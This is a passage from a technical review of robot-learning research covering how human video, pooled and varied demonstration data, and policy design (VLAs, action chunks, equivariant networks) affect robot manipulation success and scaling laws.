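The third row is more surprising. Randomly altering the colours and brightness of the robot's training images seems to have helped more than adding 49,000 hours of human video. Against new backgrounds, human video would match it only at about 800,000 hours, if success kept rising at the same rate beyond 50,000. The figures come from separate experiments, though, and altering the images suits a test that changes how the scene looks. It would probably not teach a robot to use a syringe. But it costs almost nothing, so a laboratory should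 try it before paying for footage. A study that leaves it out may credit human video with robustness that altering the images could have provided.

A direct comparison of VLAs and world-action models is less favourable to video prediction than DreamZero's results. Yuan and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same human and robot data and fine-tuned them on the same tasks. The models' success rates were 43.8% and 45.4%, too close to show which is better. Extra human video reduced the VLA's errors slightly more, and the world-action model benefited little from it when its video generator was smaller. Predicting video seems to help mainly when the generator is large and the robot must work in an unfamiliar place without demonstrations of the task. When demonstrations are available, the simpler and faster VLA may do as well.

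Robots still need robot data to perform tasks reliably. Ma and colleagues tested a larger model on a robot it had never trained on, with no demonstrations and only a picture of the desired result. As its pre-training grew from 2,005 to 14,618 hours of robot recordings, its success on RoboTwin rose from 2.8% to 11.5%. Adding tens of thousands of hours of human video raised it only to 13.9%. On real robots, 45,900 hours of human video increased success across 20 tasks from 20.0% to 30.5%, a useful gain, but the robot still failed most of the time. Fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations per task, with some further changes to the training, took the same family of models to 92.7% on RoboTwin in familiar scenes. A company with a million hours of human video will therefore still need people to operate its robots to record demonstrations.

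## How performance grows with recorded action data

Human video can reduce the need for action recordings from robots and hand-held grippers, but has not eliminated it. These recordings are expensive, so a laboratory needs to know how much each additional thousand hours will improve its robot and what those hours should contain.

### Pooling data from many laboratories

O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) built *Open X-Embodiment* by combining 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories. To test whether one robot can learn from another's recordings, they retrained two Google policies, RT-1 and RT-2, on data from nine kinds of robot arm. They did little to reconcile the recordings, so the same seven-number action command could produce different movements on different arms.

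Pooling helped most where data were scarce. On five small datasets, the retrained RT-1 succeeded about 50% more often on average than the models that the laboratories had built for their own robots. It beat an ordinary RT-1 trained on a single dataset by a similar margin, so the design can't explain the gain. Robots that already had large datasets gave a different result:

| Test | RT-1, that robot's data only | RT-1, pooled data | RT-2, pooled data |
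|---|---|---|---|
| Google's robot | 92% | 73% | 91% |
| WidowX arm at Stanford | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX arm at Berkeley | 30% | 27% | 30% |

Adding data from all the robots made RT-1 worse, apparently because the model, with 35 million parameters, was too small to learn from them all at once. RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, did not have this problem.

Pooling also gave RT-2 new skills. O'Neill and colleagues asked Google's robot to do tasks that appeared only in Bridge, a dataset recorded on the WidowX arm. RT-2 succeeded 27.3% of the time when its robot data came only from Google's robot, 75.8% with the pooled data, and 42.8% with the pooled data excluding Bridge. Its success with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds hardly changed (62% and 61%), probably because its web training already covered them.

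The new skills depended on the model as well as the data. A 5-billion-parameter RT-2 trained on the same pool scored 44.4% on the Bridge tasks, but only 14.5% without earlier camera images as input and 0% without pretraining on web data.

### Variety against repetition

Pooled datasets differ in robots, rooms, objects and tasks all at once, so they can't show which differences matter. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) varied places, objects and demonstrations separately. They recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on a real robot. The two tasks were pouring from a bottle into a mug and putting a computer mouse on its pad. A tester scored each step from 0 to 3 without knowing which policy was running, and the total was rescaled so that 1 is perfect. Every test used places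 or objects that the policy had not seen in training.

To fit a scaling law, researchers train the same model on increasing amounts of data and measure the error each time. They plot the logarithm of the error against the logarithm of the amount of data. If the points lie close to a straight line, the error follows a power law, and the slope of the line is the exponent.

For the mouse task, Lin and colleagues recorded in 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 places, each with a different mouse and pad. The scores were 0.13, 0.15, 0.39, 0.56, 0.79 and 0.92. If X is the number of places, a straight-line fit to the logarithms gives:

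1 − score = 1.26 · X^(−0.68)

Doubling the number of places therefore cuts the shortfall by about 38%. Lin and colleagues predict that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places, 37 times as many as they tried, but the formula is unreliable so far outside the data. It already fails for one place, where it gives a shortfall of 1.26 although the shortfall can't exceed 1. At 32 places the robot did better than the formula predicts, which suggests that 1,191 is too many. But the formula has no term for errors that more data can't remove, because the team thought six data points were too few to estimate one. If those errors lower the score by more than 0.01, the robot would never reach 0.99.

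Repeating demonstrations in the same places helped much less. In one test, pouring scored 0.48 with 64 demonstrations and 0.78 with 400, then stayed between 0.73 and 0.80 all the way up to 6,400. The next table compares policies that each trained on about 450 demonstrations:

| Places, each with its own object | Demonstrations in each place | Pouring score | Mouse score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 112 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
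| 8 | 56 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 28 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 32 | 14 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

These results can help a team decide how to divide its recording time. Suppose it has 25 hours to record data for the mouse task, a demonstration takes 30 seconds, and moving to a new place with a new mouse takes 25 minutes. It could record 100 demonstrations in each of 20 places, 50 in each of 30, or 25 in each of 40. The formula predicts scores of 0.84, 0.88 and 0.90, but it is based on policies trained on about 110 demonstrations per place. Fifty seem to do just as well, while 25 are probably too few, because with 32 places, going from 56 demonstrations each to 28 lowered the score from 0.93 to 0.87. The team should therefore choose 30 places, although it would record 1,500 demonstrations instead of the 2,000 possible with 20 places.

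Lin and colleagues tested their recommendation of 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places on two new tasks. Four people collected the data in an afternoon. In unfamiliar places, the robot folded towels 87.5% of the time and unplugged chargers 90% of the time. But each policy could do only one task, and they didn't examine how many tasks a robot must be trained on before it can do a new one.

The model mattered in this study too. With the same pouring demonstrations, replacing a small image encoder with a large one of the same type raised the score from 0.66 to 0.90. The large encoder scored only 0.03 without pre-training on images. Enlarging the part of the model that generates movements didn't help.

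### Prediction error and completed tasks

Robot trials are slow, so many scaling laws are based on a model's prediction error on recordings held out from training. This error is the average squared difference between the movements the model predicts and those the person made. A computer can calculate it overnight without a robot.

But a policy with a lower average error can perform worse. Suppose two policies predict the actions in a 200-step recording of a gripper picking up a mouse. The first is off by 2 mm at every step, so its mean squared error is 4. The second is off by 1 mm at 190 steps and by 7 mm at the ten steps where the gripper closes, so its mean squared error is 3.4. The second policy has the lower error but is more likely to miss the mouse. The recording also follows the person's path, whereas a robot has to continue from wherever its own mistakes have taken it.

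When Lin and colleagues varied places and objects together in the pouring task, prediction error fell as the robot's score rose (a correlation of −0.98). When they varied only the objects, the correlation was −0.73, and the error rose at one point when they added more objects. Prediction error was most misleading when they changed how they trained the image encoder. Training only small add-on matrices gave an error of 0.0049 and a robot score of 0.72, while training the whole encoder gave a higher error, 0.0060, but also a higher score, 0.90. Prediction error is therefore useful for spotting a bad policy, but a company that reports only prediction error has not shown that its robots are improving.

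### Exponents across the field

Failure rates fell unusually fast with more data in Lin and colleagues' experiments. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, reviewed 327 papers and fitted power laws to the failure rates in those that varied the amount of data. Only 13% of the papers included a scaling experiment on data, model size or computation. Across 131 experiments on data, the exponent had a mean of −0.28 and a median of −0.22. Lin and colleagues' exponents ranged from −0.45 to −0.84, partly because they counted places and objects, while most studies count demonstrations.

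Halving the failure rate, which Sartor and Thompson call doubling performance, takes about 24 times as much data at the median exponent. It takes about 6 times as much for familiar tasks (exponent −0.39) and nearly 90 times as much for unfamiliar ones (−0.16). The best success rate in each experiment averaged 67%. Raising that to 99% at the median exponent would take about 10 million times as much data, so no company will do so just by adding more of the same recordings.

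These exponents are rough. Many experiments used only three amounts of data, and the formula has three adjustable numbers, so a close fit is almost guaranteed. Sartor and Thompson also left out experiments with exponents outside the range from −1 to 0, which excludes any in which more data made the robot worse. They conclude that robots improve faster with scale than language models do, but they compare robots' failure rates with language models' errors in predicting text, which are different quantities.

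### Generalist's half a million hours

Generalist AI, a robotics company, has trained on far more data than any of these studies used. It offers its models to business partners, and it is the only source for the results in this part.

In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* introduced a model trained on 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation. Generalist said it was adding 10,000 hours a week. The smallest version, with 1 billion parameters, soon stopped improving as training continued, while versions with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. Generalist measured prediction error, and if that is a good guide, the model size needed to keep improving on this data is somewhere between 1 and 6 billion parameters. This agrees with RT-1's results on pooled data, and it is a problem for small models that have to run on board a robot.

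Generalist's fitted law has the same form as those for language models:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

D is the number of recorded movements used in pre-training, and L is the prediction error after fine-tuning on a particular task. The company fits D_c and α to its measurements and uses the formula to estimate, for example, how well a model would handle clothes after training on a billion movements. Some error would probably remain even with unlimited data, since people don't all do a task in the same way, but the formula implies that it would shrink to zero.

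Generalist also tested GEN-0 on real robots, with evaluators who didn't know which model was running. More pre-training raised success rates when the models had only 5.6 hours of recordings for the task. The highest success rates, up to 99%, also needed more than 550 hours of task recordings.

Generalist says that quality and variety matter more than volume, based on a comparison of eight pre-training datasets from different suppliers. The differences in prediction error were small, with less than 5% between the best and worst on dexterous tasks. One supplier's mixed dataset had the worst or second-worst prediction error in every group of tasks, but was best or second-best on reverse KL divergence, which penalises a model for movements far from what the person did even if its other attempts are close. Generalist did not report robot trials for the eight models trained on these datasets, so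 the comparison doesn't show which dataset to buy.

GEN-1 followed in April 2026. Generalist pre-trained it on more than 500,000 hours of recordings from people wearing low-cost devices, with no robot data, then used about an hour of robot data for each task. The company reports these success rates:

| Task | GEN-0 without pre-training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
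| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The rise in success rate from 19% to 64% is good evidence that pre-training data improves performance, because the model was otherwise the same. The later rise to 99% is harder to attribute to data, because Generalist also changed the pre-training method, added reinforcement learning and altered how the model runs on the robot. The amount of data had not quite doubled, which with an exponent of −0.3 would have cut the failure rate from 36% to about 30%, but GEN-1's failure rate was 1%. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, unless the new data was much better than the old.

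The headline figures are averages over only three tasks, and Generalist says that some other tasks it tried did not reach 99%. But one robot folded 200 boxes in a row, which makes a true failure rate above 1.5% on that task unlikely if the run was typical.

A later model needs even less data for simple movements. According to Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, the model succeeds 83% of the time on short tasks after a brief update on five minutes of data for each, and 59% of the time without the update, after a demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. GPT-6 Astra did worse on RoboDojo after being shown an example. A model trained on actions may be better at imitating them, but the two tests are too different to tell.

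### Xiaomi's tests in unfamiliar homes

Xiaomi also has a commercial interest, but it describes its experiments in more detail and has published its code and model. It had more than 100,000 hours of gripper recordings, too many for people to label by hand. Software cut them into clips of equal length, and a VLM described how the gripper and objects moved in each one. This took about two weeks. The model learned to follow ordinary instructions in the second stage of training, which used about 10,000 hours of mostly robot data.

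The company's computing budget limited its scaling tests to about 20,000 hours of the gripper data. It pre-trained models on different shares of that data, put them all through the same second stage of training, and tested them on a real robot without further training. The tests covered four familiar tasks, including putting away shoes and tidying a sofa, in new rooms with new objects.

| Pre-training on gripper data | Parameters | Success rate |
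|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 billion | 26% |
| 2,500 hours | 5.1 billion | 53% |
| 10,000 hours | 5.1 billion | 69% |
| 20,000 hours | 5.1 billion | 75% |
| 20,000 hours | 2.6 billion | 61% |
| 20,000 hours | 10.5 billion | 79% |

The gain from 26% to 75% is the best public evidence that data recorded without a robot improves a real robot's performance in unfamiliar places. It is far too large to be chance, and only the gripper data changed.

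The gains show no sign of saturation, as Xiaomi says, but they are shrinking quickly. The first 2,500 hours added 27 points and the last 10,000 added 6. The failure rates of 47%, 31% and 25% fit a power law with an exponent of about −0.3. If the trend continued, halving the 25% failure rate would take about 200,000 hours of data, twice what Xiaomi has. At the wages Chinese collectors earn, the extra 180,000 hours would cost at least 3.6 million yuan (about $540,000) before equipment and processing. A large company can easily afford that, but the next halving would cost ten times as much.

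Prediction error and robot performance also led to different conclusions about model size. Xiaomi concluded that the amount of data is the main bottleneck, because adding data reduced prediction error more than enlarging the model did. On the robot, however, doubling the model from 2.6 to 5.1 billion parameters added 14 points, while doubling the data from 10,000 to 20,000 hours added 6. Doubling the model again added only 4 points, a difference that would take about 1,700 trials of each model to confirm. A laboratory with a small model and plenty of data might therefore do better to enlarge the model first.

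Xiaomi then fine-tuned the full model on four new tasks, with 10 trials of each. With an average of 9 hours of demonstrations per task, it succeeded 75% of the time, against 40% for π0.5. With 36 hours, the success rates were 85% and 53%. On refilling a printer, the Xiaomi model's success rate fell from 70% to 60% with four times as much data, but that is a difference of one trial and could be due to chance. The two models also differ in design and fine-tuning method, so these results can't show how much of the lead came from the gripper recordings.

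Even with 100,000 hours of data, the model still could not perform many skills. It succeeded 13.9% of the time on RoboDojo, which was the best result when Xiaomi published it in July 2026, but Astra reached 22.5% two months later.

### When more data misleads a policy

More recordings can also make a policy worse. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, gave three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment the instruction to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene. All three tried to pick up a Coke can instead. The spoon task came from Bridge and the can task from Google's RT-1 data. The policies had apparently learned to recognise which dataset a scene resembled and to ignore the instruction.

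Xing and colleagues call this shortcut learning, meaning that a model relies on a feature that happens to accompany the right action but doesn't cause it. They trace it to how the data was collected. Each laboratory recorded a few tasks in a few rooms from a few camera positions, so recordings within a dataset are similar, while the datasets look quite different from one another. They compared the first images of the recordings and found that individual datasets were far less varied than the collections used to train vision models. Even DROID, which was designed to be varied, was several orders of magnitude less varied by their measure.

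Their mathematical argument considers two datasets of equal size with no tasks or camera views in common. The link between view and task, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the view gives away the task), is:

link = 4 / (C + 4)

C is the total variety of tasks and views in both datasets, measured in bits. If each dataset has one task and one view, C is 0 and the link is 1. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common views, C is 8 (2 bits for tasks and 2 for views in each dataset) and the link is one third. With sixteen of each, the link is still 0.2. Variety within the datasets therefore weakens the shortcut only gradually. Overlap between them works better, because the link disappears if both contain the same tasks and views in the same proportions.

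Xing and colleagues tested this in simulation. They paired each of two sets of object positions with its own range of camera angles during training, then swapped the angles in the test. Three policies failed completely when the ranges were narrow and far apart, but began to succeed when the ranges were wider or closer together. One of them, π0, failed despite pre-training on a large amount of robot data.

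More variety could also lower performance. When the researchers increased the number of camera angles from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own angle, one policy's success rate in the swapped test fell to zero because each new angle had become another clue to the task.

π0 was fine-tuned for a real arm on recordings that always showed one object from one camera and a second object from another. When the cameras were swapped, the robot often went for the wrong object.

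| Training data | Success with cameras swapped | Tendency to do the wrong task (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 20% | 0.6 |
| With a third object filmed from both cameras | 75% | 0 |
| With computer-generated images from the other camera | 55% | 0.15 |

The third object connected the two sets of recordings, although the robot never saw the first two objects from the opposite cameras. A laboratory could do the same by recording one shared task at every site. Generating the missing views recovered much of the gain without any new recording. Digitally swapping the objects between scenes reduced the tendency to do the wrong task from 0.8 to 0.25 on a real arm and from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation.

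Xing and colleagues used small datasets in these experiments and did not show that their remedies would repair the full Open X-Embodiment collection. They also didn't test whether a different architecture or training objective would resist the shortcut. LangForce suggests that a different objective might, since its own makes the model rely more on the instruction.

Shortcut learning also limits when Lin and colleagues' advice applies. They recommend using a new object in every new place, which is safe when the robot has only one task, because the right movement is nearly the same everywhere. But if a company trained one robot on many tasks and recorded a different task in each home, the home would reveal the task, just as the camera angle did in the experiment with ten tasks and ten camera angles. The company should record several tasks in every home and repeat each task in many homes, even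 though it will then cover fewer homes for the same money.

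## What architecture changes when the data stay the same

Lin, Xing and their colleagues mostly varied the training data and kept the policies fixed. Other researchers have trained policies with different designs on the same demonstrations. The comparison is imperfect when the policies start from different VLMs, but these experiments give the best estimates of how much policy design matters.

### A VLA with almost nothing added

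Ye, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StarVLA-α*, began with a deliberately plain VLA. It adds a small network to Qwen3-VL, a 4-billion-parameter VLM, to turn one of the VLM's internal outputs directly into a chunk of movements. The model receives only current camera images and an instruction, without readings of the robot's joints, and was not pre-trained on robot data. They then added common extras one at a time and tried other ways of producing the movements.

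The table shows success rates on RoboTwin, the simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. The second column adds 500 more varied demonstrations per task.

| Version | 50 demonstrations per task | 550 demonstrations per task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 50.3% | 88.2% |
| Movements as FAST tokens | 46.4% | 72.5% |
| Movements by flow matching, as in π0 | 50.8% | 88.1% |
| Separate flow-matching module beside the VLM | 48.8% | 88.0% |
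| Joint readings added | 60.8% | 88.0% |
| Two earlier images added | 44.8% | 87.4% |
| Pre-trained on Open X-Embodiment | 30.2% | 83.6% |
| Pre-trained on data from similar robots | 63.6% | 88.6% |

Giving the model joint readings raised its score by ten points with 50 demonstrations but made no difference with 550. Most of the other design changes also made less than a point of difference with the large dataset. FAST tokens were the exception, lowering the score by 4 points with the small dataset and by 16 with the large one, so more data does not make up for every design choice.

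The extra demonstrations raised the plain model's score by 38 points, more than any design change did. More data also helped on RoboCasa, where going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations per task raised the success rate from 9.8% to 53.8%. The three versions that output continuous movements scored within five points of one another there.

The choice of data could also lower performance more than any design choice. Pre-training on Open X-Embodiment cut the RoboCasa score from 53.8% to 27.8%, possibly because the action commands in that collection are inconsistent. The result may also depend on how the team pre-trained the model, since an earlier study found that the same collection helped a policy that had only ten demonstrations per task.

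Model size mattered up to a point. Replacing a 2-billion-parameter VLM with a 4-billion-parameter one added 18 points on tasks with the WidowX arm, but increasing the size to 8 billion added less than one more point. Generalist's GEN-0 showed a similar threshold, though on far more data.

On RoboChallenge, a public test with real robots, the plain model succeeded 33.6% of the time over 11 tasks, compared with 12.7% for π0.5. Ye and colleagues conclude that elaborate designs add less than people assume. The RoboChallenge result shows that a plain design can compete, but it is weak support for their conclusion because π0.5 also has a different VLM and different training data.

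### Chunks, tokens, memory and a second module

Li, Li and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier and broader comparison, known as RoboVLMs, in *What Matters in Building Vision-Language-Action Models for Generalist Robots*. They combined eight VLMs with four ways of turning a VLM into a policy in more than 600 experiments. Their main test was Calvin, scored by the average number of tasks completed out of five.

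**Action chunks** made one of the largest differences. Besides saving computation, a chunk keeps the robot on one course. If operators passed a cup on the left in some demonstrations and on the right in others, a policy that chooses again at every step can start left and then switch to the right. Li and colleagues compared executing the whole predicted chunk with executing only its first movement and then predicting again. In an unfamiliar scene, the robot completed 3.68 tasks on average with the whole chunk and 2.45 with only the first movement. In a scene from the training data, the gap was smaller, 4.09 against 3.56.

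**Discrete tokens** did badly in a 2024 comparison by Li and colleagues. With the PaliGemma VLM, a policy that sorted movements into bins completed an average of 0.44 tasks, while one that output continuous numbers completed 4.04. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to rounding errors that accumulate over a long sequence of tasks. But they trained each model for at most five passes over the data, and OpenVLA, which also uses bins, needed 27. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the weakness of tokens. In the StarVLA-α tests, the gap was much smaller: FAST tokens scored 45.0% on RoboCasa, against 53.8% for continuous numbers.

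The method of generating continuous outputs hardly mattered. Flow matching completed an average of 3.68 tasks in the unfamiliar scene, and a network that predicted the actions directly completed 3.57. This is surprising, because flow matching is supposed to prevent the policy from averaging the left and right routes round the cup. One explanation is that demonstrations in these benchmarks rarely take different routes in the same situation.

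*What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (2026) credits part of OpenVLA-OFT's success to training on the absolute error instead of the squared error. If six operators in ten passed 5 cm to the left of the cup's centre and four passed 5 cm to the right, minimising the squared error gives the mean, 1 cm to the left, which hits the cup, while minimising the absolute error gives the median, 5 cm to the left, which misses it.

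**Memory of past images** has improved results in some tests and worsened them in others. In Li and colleagues' tests with PaliGemma, a separate network that combined information from several past moments raised the Calvin score from 4.04 to 4.42. Feeding the past images and actions straight into the VLM gave 4.25 and used much more computing power. But adding two earlier images to the plain StarVLA-α model lowered its RoboCasa score from 39.4% to 33.2% with 100 demonstrations per task. The effect depends on both the task and how memory is added. A robot that can see everything it needs gains little from past images, but the Open-HumanWAM model, which sees only the current image, did very poorly on RoboDojo's memory tasks.

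Many robot models now pair a large, slow module with a small, fast one. Li and colleagues tested π0's version, in which each layer has separate weights for movements. With flow matching, this design raised the score in the unfamiliar scene from 3.68 to 3.84 but lowered it in the familiar one from 4.10 to 3.84. The researchers suggest that separate weights protect what the VLM learned from the web, which helps in new places, but keep it from specialising in known ones. Knowledge insulation protects the VLM further by blocking the action module's corrections during training, which *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* calls an emerging trend. In the StarVLA-α tests, the model with a separate module scored 52.8% on RoboCasa and the plain model scored 53.8%, so the main reason to use a separate module is speed.

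A large VLM can still outperform a small policy trained on the same demonstrations. In *VITA-VLA*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter VLM to reproduce the internal signals that Seer, a small policy, uses for movement. They then attached Seer's movement decoder to the VLM and trained the combination further. On a real two-armed robot, the combined model succeeded 82% of the time, about 17 percentage points more than Seer. The VLM had also been trained on web data, so the gain doesn't come from architecture alone.

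Later work has contradicted one of Li and colleagues' main findings in RoboVLMs, that KosMos and PaliGemma were clearly the best VLMs to build on. Zhang and colleagues object that the study did not treat every VLM consistently, and in their own comparison Kosmos-2 came last on Calvin. The study's finding in favor of continuous movements has held up better.

### Building geometry into the policy

The changes so far leave the model to learn from examples how space works. Another approach is to build some of that knowledge in. If a cup lies 10 cm straight ahead, the gripper should move by (10, 0). If someone turns the whole tabletop by 30 degrees, the correct movement turns too and becomes (8.7, 5). An ordinary policy has to learn this from demonstrations at many angles. An equivariant policy turns its output with the scene by construction:

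π(g·o) = g·π(o)

Here o is what the robot observes and g is a rotation. *Equivariant diffusion policy for sample-efficient robotic manipulation* (Wang, Hart and colleagues, 2026) builds this property into Diffusion Policy. The network uses the same weights to compute a separate set of features for each of several directions. With eight directions, turning the scene by 45 degrees moves each set of features to the next direction, and the last layer converts that shift into a movement turned by 45 degrees.

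The policy starts from random noise, which is equally likely to point in any direction. If every step that removes noise turns with the scene, the finished movement does too. Wang and colleagues include only rotations about the vertical axis, because tipping the table over would change how gravity affects the task.

On 12 simulated tasks with 100 demonstrations each, the new version of the equivariant policy had a success rate 34.5 percentage points higher than ordinary Diffusion Policy. The team's original version had led by about 22 points. The rest of the gain came from using a point cloud (the three-dimensional positions of visible surfaces) as input and from also adjusting automatically when objects shift sideways or up and down. Point clouds suit the method because turning a table simply rotates the points, whereas in a photograph taken at a slant, the turn also changes the shapes.

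Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Pix2Act*, compared several of these policies on ten of the tasks, again with 100 demonstrations each.

| Policy | Input | Symmetry | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP3 | Point cloud | None | 21.8% |
| Diffusion Policy | Images | None | 28.3% |
| Equivariant Diffusion Policy | Images | Built into the network | 53.6% |
| Equivariant Diffusion Policy | Voxels (small cubes of space) | Built into the network | 63.1% |
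| Pix2Act | Images | Mostly from altered training data | 75.2% |

Three-dimensional input helped the equivariant policy by about ten points, but DP3, which has 3D input but no built-in symmetry, did worse than the ordinary image-only policy, so adding a depth camera doesn't guarantee better performance. The voxel version beat Diffusion Policy by more here than in Wang and colleagues' own tests. The tasks differ slightly, and this Diffusion Policy did much worse on block stacking than theirs did, so part of the lead may come from a weak baseline.

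Pix2Act gets most of its symmetry from the data. It predicts the paths of four points on the gripper as lines in the pictures from two cameras mounted near the gripper. Software then combines the two pictures to recover the movement in three dimensions. Because the paths lie in the picture, rotating a training picture and its paths by the same angle gives a new, correct example without collecting more data. Pix2Act also has its own network and camera arrangement, so the comparison can't show how much of the 75.2% comes from the rotated pictures.

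Built-in symmetry helps most when test scenes vary in ways the symmetry covers. *SE(3)-Equivariant Diffusion Policy in Spherical Fourier Space* (2025) describes a policy that handles rotations in every direction, including tilts. The policy's lead over other policies grew as the researchers tilted the scenes further.

The team behind the equivariant Diffusion Policy also varied the number of demonstrations in its first round of tests. These are the success rates of the voxel version and of ordinary Diffusion Policy on three of the tasks:

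| Task | Equivariant, 100 | Ordinary, 100 | Ordinary, 200 | Ordinary, 1,000 | Equivariant, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking three blocks | 75% | 38% | 72% | 94% | 91% |
| Threading | 39% | 17% | 35% | 59% | 55% |
| Fitting a square nut | 39% | 8% | 19% | 46% | 63% |

On the first two tasks, built-in symmetry helped about as much as doubling the number of demonstrations, and the ordinary policy had caught up by 1,000 demonstrations. On the third task, symmetry helped more than doubling the demonstrations did, and it still gave a 17-point lead at 1,000. A laboratory that can record only 100 demonstrations has a good reason to build in symmetry. These results don't show what would happen with 100,000 hours of data.

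### Whether symmetry still pays at scale

Sutton's essay names symmetries among the things that researchers should not build in. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) tested this advice on a physics problem in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* They simulated 400,000 short scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. They then trained a standard transformer, and one that respects rotations, reflections and shifts in space, to predict where every object would be a moment later. They varied the training computation from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations.

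The best error L for a given amount of computation C followed a power law for each model:

standard: L = 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: L = 0.14 / C^0.236

The equivariant model, which has symmetry built in, had about half the standard transformer's error over the range tested. By the first formula, the standard transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error.

If the two fitted lines were exact, they would cross at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the researchers' figure of 10²⁵ for the largest language models of the time. But the two exponents are too close to tell apart statistically, so this doesn't show that the advantage would ever disappear. Counting operations also overstates the equivariant model's advantage, because its software used the chips less efficiently. Two models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, which could cancel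 most of the benefit.

When data were scarce, the standard model did much worse than the model with built-in symmetry, but randomly rotating and shifting the training scenes closed the gap after thousands of passes over the data. This augmentation could therefore replace built-in symmetry when training examples were limited, but not when computation was limited.

A newer study, *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025), found a larger effect. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained four kinds of network on 34 million molecular examples to predict the forces on atoms. In the formula error = a·N^(−b) + g, where N is the amount of data, b was 0.31 for the network without built-in rotational symmetry and 0.75 for the one with the most elaborate built-in geometry. Halving the error would take about nine times as much data for the first and two and a half times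 as much for the second. Brehmer and colleagues had found that symmetry lowered a, but here it raised b, so its advantage grew with the amount of data.

The advantage also held when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured real training time. Teaching the plain network the symmetry through an extra training term did not change how its error fell with computation, and rotating its training data did not stop the gap from widening. However, the four networks differ in more than their symmetry, and the plain one got worse when it was made deeper, so some of the gap may reflect a weak baseline. The best evidence against that is that adding more detailed geometry within a single design also improved the exponent.

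*How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes the opposite trend in other fields, away from strictly equivariant networks and towards ordinary transformers trained on altered data. These transformers often perform about as well, are simpler and need less computation to run. The paper's main example is AlphaFold 3, the protein-structure model, which dropped the built-in symmetry of AlphaFold 2. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) measured how well 410 image classifiers had learned symmetries. More data, larger models and better training improved this far more than a network change designed for that purpose. But the classifiers were less equivariant on images unlike their training data, and a robot in an unfamiliar home will often encounter such images.

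Neither scaling study involved a robot. A molecule in empty space behaves the same whichever way it points, but a robot arm bolted to a table can reach farther in some directions than others, and its cameras are fixed. Built-in symmetry should therefore help a robot policy less than it helps a model of atoms. The evidence for using symmetry is strong for a policy trained on 100 demonstrations, but nobody has published a direct test for a model trained on 100,000 hours of recordings.

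### Better data for a simpler policy

Better data can outweigh a better architecture even when the amount of data stays the same. *OneDemo* (2026) describes a system that produces training recordings in simulation by editing a demonstration. The researchers trained a simple recurrent network, an older type that processes a sequence one step at a time, on these recordings. They compared it with policies trained on an equal number of recordings from an earlier generator, DexMimicGen. The table shows results for three of the nine tasks.

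| Task | Recurrent network, earlier data | Diffusion Policy, earlier data | Recurrent network, OneDemo data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threading | 68.0% | 69.3% | 100% |
| Transport | 57.3% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Box cleanup | 94.7% | 92.0% | 100% |

With the earlier data, switching from the recurrent network to Diffusion Policy helped a lot on one task and hardly at all on the other two. Keeping the recurrent network but replacing the data solved all three. Over the nine tasks, the recurrent network's average rose from 76.3% to 99.6% with the new data.

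The earlier figures come from another team, so differences in training may account for part of the gain. Recordings derived from one demonstration are also probably consistent and easy to imitate, which may help less in a real kitchen. Brooks would also point out that someone had to design the system that edits the demonstration.

### Why nearly everyone uses a transformer

Almost all large robot policies now contain a transformer. Xu and colleagues report that the field is converging on pre-trained vision-language models as the core of the policy, although a few projects, such as RoboMamba, use a different kind of network that processes long sequences with less computation. People who think data matters more can point out that laboratories have stopped competing over the basic design. Others can reply that the transformer became standard because it was better, which would make it the most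 important architectural choice.

Convergence on the transformer is poor evidence for either view, because the transformer is available already trained on web data. A roboticist who chooses another network usually gives up that training, and Zhang and colleagues found that policies trained from scratch do much worse. A fair test would first train a rival network on the same web data, which few robotics laboratories can afford.

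The differences in recent comparisons are also small partly because researchers had already dropped many of the bad designs. Ye and colleagues compared options that the field had already found to work, while the 2024 comparison still included one that completed 0.44 tasks out of five.

Transformers don't win everywhere either. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left standard transformers out of their study because training became unstable as the models grew.

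### Speed on the robot

Suppose a policy takes 0.2 seconds to compute a prediction. If it predicts one movement at a time, it can send five commands a second. If it predicts movements in chunks of ten, it can send 50. But if the robot computes the next chunk while it executes the current one, the last command in a chunk depends on an image that is 0.4 seconds old, and a cup sliding at 25 cm a second travels 10 cm in that time. More recordings could teach the policy better movements, but they would not make the same network compute faster.

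Design can make a policy faster. Li and colleagues report that executing whole chunks of actions lets a VLA run at more than 30 commands a second. The earlier equivariant Diffusion Policy was slow because it needed many steps to turn noise into a movement. *EfficientFlow* (2025) describes an equivariant policy that needs only a few, and reports a higher success rate as well. World-action models are still slower than VLAs.

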